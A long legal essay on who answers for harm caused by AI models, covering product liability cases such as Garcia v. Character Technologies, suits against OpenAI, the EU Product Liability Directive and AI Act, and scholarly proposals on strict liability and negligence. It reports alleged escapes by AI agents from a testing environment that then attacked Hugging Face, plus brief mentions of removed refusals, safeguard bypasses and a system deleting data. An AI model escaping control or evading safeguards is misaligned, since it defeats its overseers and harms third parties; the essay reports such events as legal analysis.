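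American judges developed that rule for customers who could not find out what had gone wrong. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The majority of the California Supreme Court let the jury infer from the explosion that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor reached the same result but would have held the bottler liable even if it had not been careless, partly because an injured person can hardly know how a manufacturer makes its goods. California adopted Traynor's view in 1963, and most other states followed.

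Traynor's reasoning fits AI models well. Somebody harmed by a model's answer cannot examine how the provider trained the model, while the provider has its own test results and records of earlier failures. The provider also earns money from the model's use, so it can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers through its price instead of leaving it with the person harmed.

The model provider can also correct a fault once for everybody. Suppose a thousand businesses use the same model, and it sometimes encourages suicide in users who talk about it. If retraining costs the provider $2 million and a filter costs each business $20,000, the businesses would have to spend $20 million to fix the same fault, and some of them would not bother. The provider of a hosted model can also act after the sale, whereas a bottler can do nothing comparable once the bottle has left the factory. Ramakrishnan's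 *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists watching for suspicious requests, checking a user's age or profession, and cutting off a customer who tries to remove the safeguards.

The argument is weaker for faults that depend on the setting. A model that refuses to discuss maximum drug doses is safer in a teenager's homework app but worse in a hospital pharmacy. No single correction suits both, and the provider may not know which one it is serving.

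### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's case is the leading test of this view because she sued both the company that ran the chatbot her son used and Google, which did not run it. The facts below are her account, which Judge Anne Conway had to accept as true when ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025).

Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people would read too much meaning into a model's text. The two men left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in exchange for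 a note it could convert into shares. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to Character's model, and Google rehired both founders. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes this as a product developed in Google, spun out, and then brought partly back.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and over. He became attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, spent more and more time alone, and saw a therapist who did not know about the app. In February 2024, he injured himself moments after one of the characters asked him to come home to it, and he died an hour later.

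Garcia could sue under product liability law only if Character's app was a product, and courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. A federal court in Connecticut, for example, had rejected a product liability claim by a mother who said that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida judge had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. Conway held that Character's app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters that behaved like people.

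This distinction makes it harder to sue a model provider. The business that builds the app usually handles age checks, reporting tools and content settings, while the model produces the words. A plaintiff who applies Conway's test to a provider may therefore lose the complaints about those words, which fit the provider best. The characters' human manner is the exception, because Garcia traced it to the model itself.

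The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot's characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects, without explaining how they were alike. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had suggested that people make an expressive choice when they write an algorithm to exclude a particular message, but perhaps not when they leave the judgment to an AI. Character Technologies asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida for permission to appeal immediately. The question matters even more to model providers than to app makers. If a model's output is protected speech, a plaintiff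 who claims the words caused harm would struggle to sue anyone.

Under Florida's rule, Google could be liable if it had supplied a defective component or had substantially participated in integrating one. Conway ruled that Google had not supplied a component if Character had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. That protects researchers who publish methods that others copy. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Conway thought these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

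The allegation about chips only weakly supports the conclusion. Many companies rent computers from Google, and a landlord who leases out factory space does not become a designer of the goods made there. The theory is plausible because of the allegation, which Google denied, that Google had supplied the model itself. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 that it was historic to hold that a supplier of digital infrastructure could be liable in this way.

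Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character. She found that one could infer from Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA that Google actually knew Character was distributing a defective product. She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which terrorists had used the same services as everyone else, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character's needs.

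General knowledge of fraud was not enough for the buyers in *Risley*, who had to show that Uniswap knew about fraud in the particular tokens they bought. But each scam token was a separate fraud, whereas a company that distributes a defective product commits one continuing wrong, and a helper can know about the defect without having heard of any victim. If other courts accept this distinction, a provider's safety reports could become evidence that it knew its customers were selling something dangerous. Google's knowledge was about LaMDA, though, and Garcia would have had to prove at trial that Character's model had inherited the same flaws.

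Garcia's negligence claim did not depend on the app being a product. Under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others, and is in a position to control it, owes them a duty of care. Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. Of the claims the defendants challenged, she dismissed only the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

No court tested any of this on evidence. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing on 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, for good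 cause, reopen the case. Character had by then stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. That supports the argument that a company at the centre of a service can change it for everyone, although in this instance the company ran the app.

### When a model is a component

The component rule that Conway applied comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow. The rule protects suppliers who sell something useful in many products, because they cannot study every product their customers make.

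The hardest case for the rule involved DuPont, which sold Teflon to Vitek, a small Texas company that made jaw implants with it. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. In the 1990s federal appeals courts sided with DuPont because Teflon was safe for many purposes and Vitek had chosen to use it in implants. Even so, some suppliers stopped selling materials for implants for fear of lawsuits, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect them. This supports the warning that liability can cut off the supply of a general material. But Vitek's bankruptcy left the patients with no one to collect from, even though DuPont could have afforded to compensate them.

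A model provider would like courts to treat its model like Teflon. If a pharmacy builds a customer chatbot on a hosted model and the model invents a drug dose, it would probably invent doses in other apps too, so the customer can argue that the model itself is defective. If the pharmacy instead loaded an outdated dosage list and the model repeated it faithfully, the pharmacy caused the defect, and the provider is liable only if it substantially participated in the integration. Supplying a manual and a connection would not normally count as substantial participation, just as the seat maker in the Saturn case was not liable merely for designing its seats with the carmaker. Sending engineers to tune the model for pharmacies might count.

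The difficult cases fall between these. Providers often let customers rewrite a model's standing instructions, as Ramakrishnan explains. Suppose the pharmacy instructs the model to sound confident and leave out warnings, and one of the pharmacy's customers is hurt as a result. The provider can say that the pharmacy created the danger, and the injured customer can reply that a safe model would have refused the instruction. This problem did not arise with Teflon, which could not follow or refuse instructions. The provider also keeps running the model after the sale, which makes it look more like a continuing participant than DuPont did.

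Applying the word "defect" to a model is also difficult. Product liability is strictest when one item departs from its design, as a cracked bottle does. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so the customer usually has to argue that the design itself is defective. Many states then require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to proving that the maker was careless. Treating a model as a product therefore changes the outcome less than one would expect from the phrase "strict liability".

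### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length before his death, sued the company in San Francisco for product liability and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use. The defence relies on the idea, also found in the crypto cases, that the person who misuses a technology should answer for the harm. That idea fits a scammer better than a distressed teenager, because any provider of a popular chatbot should expect distressed teenagers to use it.

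Ramakrishnan cites another San Francisco suit, *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in December 2025. It concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. She had not agreed to any terms of use, so a defence based on what users accept does not apply to her estate's claim. A 2025 California statute also bars defendants from answering a civil claim by arguing, as Air Canada tried to in *Moffatt*, that the AI acted autonomously.

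States joined the litigation in 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names five OpenAI entities and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that it cites Raine's death and a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT by mid-November. They contend that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI has said that it built protections for children into ChatGPT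 and will keep improving the model.

OpenAI trains the model and also runs ChatGPT, so the plaintiffs in these cases do not have to say in which role it failed. A court could hold it liable for missing age checks, for bad training or for both, and OpenAI would pay the damages in each case. Even a complete victory for the Raine family would not establish what OpenAI owes somebody hurt by a tutoring app that another business built on its model.

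*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, is even further from a dispute between provider and deployer. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times.

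He sues under California's unfair competition law, which covers misleading the public, and under public nuisance, an old doctrine for conduct that endangers the community at large. He does not sue under product liability. According to Boone, he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

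The choice of grounds makes sense because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and nobody had bought them. Product liability law developed around goods that a company sells or distributes. If the most serious accidents happen inside laboratories, a rule for defective products will not cover them, however strictly courts apply it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law gave Derek Mobley another way to sue a software supplier. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that screened applicants using Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents, and Workday said it was neither.

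In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the claim that Workday was an agent of employers to proceed. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the ruling when discussing responsibility for automated decisions. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of a job that people traditionally did, deciding whom to reject. Lin distinguished a program that recommends some candidates and rejects others from a spreadsheet or email system, whose supplier takes no part in the decision. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. She has not found that the software discriminated.

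The agent theory requires neither a product nor a defect, and it leaves employers liable, so an applicant can sue both the supplier and the employer. It would apply to a model provider that sells an automated recruiter, because employers would be delegating the same decision. It would rarely apply to the provider of a general-purpose model that an employer had itself instructed to rank CVs, because that provider looks more like the supplier of a spreadsheet and the employer has delegated the decision to its own program. The theory also depends on discrimination statutes that already cover agents, so someone who takes a wrong dose of medicine cannot use it.

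### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 settles much of what the judge in Garcia had to work out from cases about video games. It defines software as a product, however it is delivered, and its recitals (the explanatory text at the start) treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software released outside commercial activity. The directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

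A claimant must still prove that a defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared later if an update under its control caused the defect or a missing safety update would have prevented it.

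The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the latter agreed to the integration and the component made the product defective. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the finished product's design or in instructions from that product's maker. In the pharmacy case, the model provider would be liable for the invented doses but could defend itself over the outdated list. If both firms are liable, the customer can collect the whole sum from either, and neither can exclude this liability by contract.

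The directive helps claimants most with proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose it, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant may rebut each presumption. These rules address Traynor's worry because they give the injured person access to evidence of how the product was made.

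Under the directive, only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. So someone who lost savings because an AI agent deceived them would have to rely on national law.

Wrong answers may also be hard to treat as product defects. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not a defective product after its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's recitals likewise say that information is not a product. The pharmacy's customer would argue that the product is the software and the wrong dose is its malfunction. That seems the better reading, since a newspaper does not compose a new answer for each reader, but national courts will have to decide.

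In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims for purely financial loss therefore remain subject to the fault rules of 27 national legal systems, without the planned help with proof.

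US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer who substantially modified a system, or deliberately misused it, could be liable as a developer. The bill would settle by statute whether AI systems are products, a question that Ramakrishnan notes no state court had clearly answered. Like the Clarity Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

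### Strict liability or negligence

Scholars who think providers should be liable to victims disagree about whether victims should have to prove carelessness. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that they should not. He says courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

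His argument starts from how little anyone knows about making advanced models safe. In a negligence case, the victim has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. If no one has yet invented a precaution that works, a careful developer can release a dangerous model and owe nothing. Negligence law would then give it little reason to delay the release or invent the missing precaution, whereas having to pay for all the harm would give it reason to do both.

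Weil adds punitive damages because some harms would be too large for any company to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. If the company is worth $10 billion, it can pay at most that much after the catastrophe, which makes its expected bill for the catastrophe $1 million. It will ignore the other $99 million of expected harm. Weil would have courts collect the rest when the smaller accident happens, by awarding an extra $9.9 billion in punitive damages. Multiplied by the 1 in 100 chance of the accident, that equals the missing $99 million.

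The calculation is sound, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened, and the award depends heavily on that estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right addition would be about a tenth as large. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation are constitutional, and this one would be 99 times. Weil's proposal therefore probably needs a statute. John McGinnis, a law professor whom JURIST quotes, objects to strict liability more generally. He thinks courts see the harm in front of them and miss the less visible benefits of the same system, so strict liability could keep useful AI off the market.

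Ramakrishnan makes that objection more precise. Suppose a model that finds security flaws earns its provider $1 million and prevents $10 million of losses among people who never pay for it, while criminals use it to cause $3 million of harm. The public is $8 million better off with the model. Under strict liability for misuse, the provider loses $2 million by offering the model, so it will withhold it. Under negligence, the provider pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as checking who its customers were. The numbers are invented, and the argument is weaker when the people who benefit are paying customers, because the provider can then charge them for the risk.

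Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence should be the main source of liability, partly because of what the alternatives leave out. Product liability may not cover models that a company uses internally, models that thieves steal, or many open releases. It also directs a jury's attention to the finished product instead of the company's procedures, and to consumers instead of everyone affected. He still thinks that applying it to models may be justified on balance. Under vicarious liability, a provider would pay for a model's "torts" as an employer pays for a worker's, which he thinks raises serious conceptual difficulties. For example, a court would have to decide whether the model itself had been careless, and it is unclear whether the standard should be a careful person or a typical model.

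Ramakrishnan admits that current negligence law would leave some victims without a remedy, and proposes two changes. If a careless provider's sales agent cheats a customer, or its chatbot talks to a child in a sexual way, the victim usually has no negligence claim, because the duty of care covers financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The first change would extend that duty, so that providers must take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

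His other change would let the jury find the provider careless without further evidence when a model has clearly malfunctioned. The waitress in *Escola* won on the same kind of inference. In a stronger version, the provider would have to prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan concedes that the prospect of liability may discourage companies from investigating their models' dangers, which is one reason he wants regulators to check the models before release.

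A misuse case and a malfunction case show how much the proposals differ. In the first, a criminal gets past the safeguards of a hosted model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In the second, the pharmacy's chatbot, built on the same model, states a dose ten times the safe one, and a customer falls ill.

| Rule | Misuse: the hospital | Malfunction: the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
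| American product liability | Provider pays only if the safeguards were defective and the court accepts the model as a product | Uncertain: the provider can argue that the dose is an expression, not a defect |
| EU directive | Provider pays only if the safeguards were less safe than people were entitled to expect; the criminal's part does not reduce the sum | Provider probably pays, with help for the customer on proof |
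| Weil's strict liability | Provider pays, however good its safeguards, if such attacks are among the dangers that make the activity abnormal | Provider may not pay, because wrong answers are not an extraordinary danger |
| Ramakrishnan's negligence | Provider pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution | Jury may infer carelessness from the answer alone |

Weil's rule helps the hospital patient most. It helps the pharmacy customer less than its name suggests, because strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A wrong dose is an ordinary hazard that human pharmacists also create. A court could avoid this limit by defining the danger broadly, but it would then impose strict liability for nearly everything a model does.

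Ramakrishnan's rule works better in the pharmacy case. The customer does not have to learn how the provider trained the model, and the provider can still avoid liability by showing that it had tested for such errors and that no reasonable step would have prevented this one. The rule helps less when the error is subtle. A jury can see that a chatbot that encourages suicide has malfunctioned, but it may need an expert to say whether a slightly high dose is a malfunction or a defensible opinion, and the customer then has to pay for evidence after all.

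In the hospital case, the provider's liability under negligence depends on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. If the criminal used a trick that the provider had known about for months and could have blocked, the provider is liable under both negligence and strict liability. If the trick was new and the provider had been careful, the provider is liable only under strict liability. Under negligence, the patient's family then receives nothing unless somebody can find the criminal. On balance, negligence with the malfunction rule is the better general standard for models that do ordinary work. Weil's argument for strict liability is strongest for the few models whose misuse could kill many people, because a failure would be a disaster even if the provider had been careful, and the provider alone decides whether to release the model.

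Neither scholar's standard specifies how a court should divide the pharmacy customer's loss between the provider and the pharmacy. The provider could have trained the model to look up doses instead of guessing, and the pharmacy could have had a pharmacist check the answers.

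## The view that law and contract should divide responsibility by role

In the pharmacy chatbot case, only the model provider can retrain the model, and the pharmacy decides whether a pharmacist reads the answers first. Dividing responsibility by role therefore makes each firm responsible for its own omission. Supporters of this view want the law to assign such tasks before an accident, so that neither firm can assume the other has done them.

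In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) bases the division of responsibility on four principles: control over the system, ability to foresee the harm, benefit from the system, and capability to prevent the harm. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data, which the model's maker cannot do for every hospital. The maker can find out better than any hospital whether the model reveals personal data from its training set, and can better correct it.

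The principles can conflict. A company that gives away an open-weight model may profit from its popularity while having no control over what people do with it. The benefit is a reason to hold the company responsible, and the lack of control is a reason not to. Because the four principles are not ranked, they do not settle whether it is responsible.

### The roles in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law that divides responsibility by role. Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software company builds a tool on it that screens job applications, and an employer uses the tool. The Act treats such tools as high-risk and gives each of the three firms its own duties.

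| Firm | Role under the Act | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Risk management; technical documentation; an assessment before sale; a design that allows logging and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
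| Employer | Deployer | Following the instructions; human oversight; suitable input data; keeping logs for at least six months; suspending use if a risk appears | From 2 December 2027 |

Under the Act's narrower definition, only the employer is a deployer, and the software company is a provider. The pharmacy would be both if it built its chatbot and used it in its own business.

Most of the laboratory's duties concern information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider must give firms that build on its model the intended tasks and acceptable uses, the technical specifications, instructions for integration, and details of the training and testing data. It must provide this information without being asked and keep it up to date. If the documents show that the laboratory tested the model only on English text, the software company knows that it has to do its own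 tests before selling the tool to employers in Poland.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious damage across the EU. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of free and open-source models need not write most of the documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

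### Duties in force and duties postponed

In early December 2026 the laboratory has to hand over its documents, but the software company does not yet have to use them for a risk assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. A tool already on the market when the rules begin to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

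The reason was largely practical. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

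Some duties do apply further down the chain. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, providers and deployers of certain systems have had to meet transparency rules since 2 August 2026. These rules include informing users and marking AI-generated content.

A ban in force since 2 December 2026 also divides responsibility by role. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. An advertising agency that makes lawful pictures with a badly protected image generator therefore does not break the ban, although the generator's provider may.

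### How a firm becomes a provider

Under the high-risk rules, a firm takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. For example, if an employer uses an ordinary AI office assistant to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's maker is no longer the provider of that system.

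The maker still has to help the employer comply. The 2026 amendments specify that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and add fines for refusing. But the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms of use may be enough, and any careful lawyer will include one in the standard form. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out.

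The amended Act also requires the builder of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. These rules apply only from the postponed dates.

### The one-third threshold

A different test applies to a firm that changes the model itself, for instance by training it further. The Act does not define how much change makes a new model, so the European Commission offered a test in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A firm becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a difference when the modification uses more than one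 third of the computation used to train the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that regulators will still judge each case separately.

Suppose the laboratory used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model, so the threshold is one third of that, or 10²⁵. If the software company uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune the model on old job applications, it has used 1% of the original amount and would need about 33 times as much training to reach the threshold. If it used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would become the provider of a new model, though it would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. Because the original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission would presume that the new model also poses a systemic risk, and the company would take on the heavier duties.

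The threshold usefully spares nearly everyone who adapts a model, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research on techniques for improving a model after its main training. In that research, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, yet most of the techniques studied improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Other researchers have cheaply removed a model's trained refusals, and some have accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it on harmless data. The software company could therefore change the model a good deal with its 1% without becoming a provider of the model.

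The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must document a modification below the threshold. It infers that the duty stays with the original provider, unless the modified model goes on the market under the modifying firm's name. But the original provider did not make the change, and the Act does not require the firm that did to report it. This contradicts the principle that each firm should answer for what it can see and change. It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together.

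In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining the computation threshold with an assessment of whether the modification adds or increases risks. A small but dangerous change would then count as substantial. They would use the same test in product liability law, so that a firm that became the provider of a new model would also become its manufacturer.

They also suggest a way to trace a particular failure. The provider tests the unmodified model in general conditions and keeps a copy. The firm that customises the model tests its own version in the setting where people will use it. When the pharmacy's chatbot states a dangerous dose, an investigator can put the same question to the unmodified copy. If that copy answers correctly, the fault probably lies in the pharmacy's changes.

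This test would help a court, but a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single trial proves little. Suppose the unmodified model states a dangerous dose 2 times in 1,000 and the pharmacy's version 40 times in 1,000. The pharmacy has made the error twenty times as likely, but the provider's model already made it sometimes. The test shows that both contributed, and the court must still decide how much weight to give each contribution.

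### Why the fines compensate nobody

A firm can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for most breaches of the Act, and up to 7% for prohibited practices. None of that money goes to the person harmed. The fines that the Commission's AI Office imposes over the AI systems it supervises go into the EU's general budget. An applicant whom the hiring tool rejects because of her age may complain to an authority, but the Act gives her no right to damages, so she has to sue for them under her country's discrimination law.

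Breach of a mandatory safety rule can help a victim indirectly, because it can trigger the presumption of a defect in the EU's new Product Liability Directive. However, fewer such rules cover AI systems until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

### Colorado's relative fault rule

A 2026 Colorado law divides liability between the developers and deployers of automated systems according to their relative fault. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law applies when somebody sues under the state's anti-discrimination law over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced. It replaced the state's AI Act of 2024, which the legislature had postponed in 2025. That act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

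Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the developer 60% at fault for training the tool on biased records and the employer 40% at fault for ignoring complaints. Colorado generally uses several liability in injury cases, which means each defendant owes only its own share. If courts read the new rule the same way and the developer were insolvent, the applicant would lose $60,000.

Unlike the European fines, the rule connects each firm's fault to a sum that the victim can claim. But it does not specify the percentages, so someone has to work them out after the harm. It also covers only discrimination, so it would not help the pharmacy's customer.

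### How jurors arrive at percentages

A 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that such percentages are less reliable than they look. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four scenarios: the fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

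Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks, 69 (36%) had at first blamed the AI system in at least one scenario. They blamed it much more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. Participants assigned the AI some of the fault in 37% to 40% of answers about the manuscript and the lost data, but in only 10% to 16% of answers about the weight-loss plan and the kidnapping.

Three participants each initially assigned 10% of the responsibility for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15% quite differently. The last two columns show what each division would mean for a victim who had lost $100,000.

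| What happened to the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Most the victim can recover | The same, if the user cannot pay and liability is several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| The three shared it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| The victim and the user took more than all of it | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

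How often blame moved from the deployer to the victim or the user depends on the standard of comparison. If the deployer should take responsibility for everything the AI did, as an employer does for an employee, blame moved in 71 of 97 answers (73%). If it is fair for everyone's share to grow in proportion, blame moved in only 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is safer to rely on because it does not assume that the deployer ought to take on the AI's responsibility. Even by that standard, about a quarter of the answers left the victim or the user worse off simply because the AI could not be held responsible.

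The participants were better at ranking parties by fault than at measuring how much fault each had. The researchers asked who had caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it and who could have prevented it. When one party scored higher than another on these questions, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares had been assigned at random. But two parties with the same score received shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, against 27% at random. These results are good evidence for the idea behind dividing responsibility by role, since ordinary people do connect fault with duties and the power to prevent harm, but they give little reason to trust a jury to tell 30% fault from 45%.

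Participants did not seem to be trying to control the payout. Some had learned of rules under which a few percentage points decide whether a defendant pays everything or a victim gets nothing, and they rarely moved a share across the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable. In the last row of the table, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. The victim would still lose $15,000 because the participant raised the victim's own share from 10% to 25%.

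An important limitation of the experiment is that it treated the deployer as one company and did not ask participants to divide fault between the deployer and the provider of the underlying model, a division that Colorado's rule requires. Nguyen and colleagues left out the model provider partly because they expect the two companies to settle their shares by contract. Participants also read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate.

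### What providers' contracts do

That expectation is reasonable when Microsoft builds a product on OpenAI's model, but a pharmacy that buys access online usually accepts the provider's standard terms. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms and Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models, as of 2025. All three companies revise their terms from time to time, and large customers can negotiate their own.

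| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the provider owes the customer | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | No liability for lost profits or indirect losses |
| Claims against the customer that the provider covers | Infringement of intellectual property | Infringement of intellectual property | None |
| Claims against the provider that the customer covers | Those arising from the customer's application, its inputs or a breach of the terms | Those arising from the customer's inputs or a breach of the use rules | Those arising from the customer's use or distribution of the model |
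| Example from the use policy | No automated high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review | Review by a qualified professional for some uses in areas such as health and law | Users must learn of the system's known dangers |

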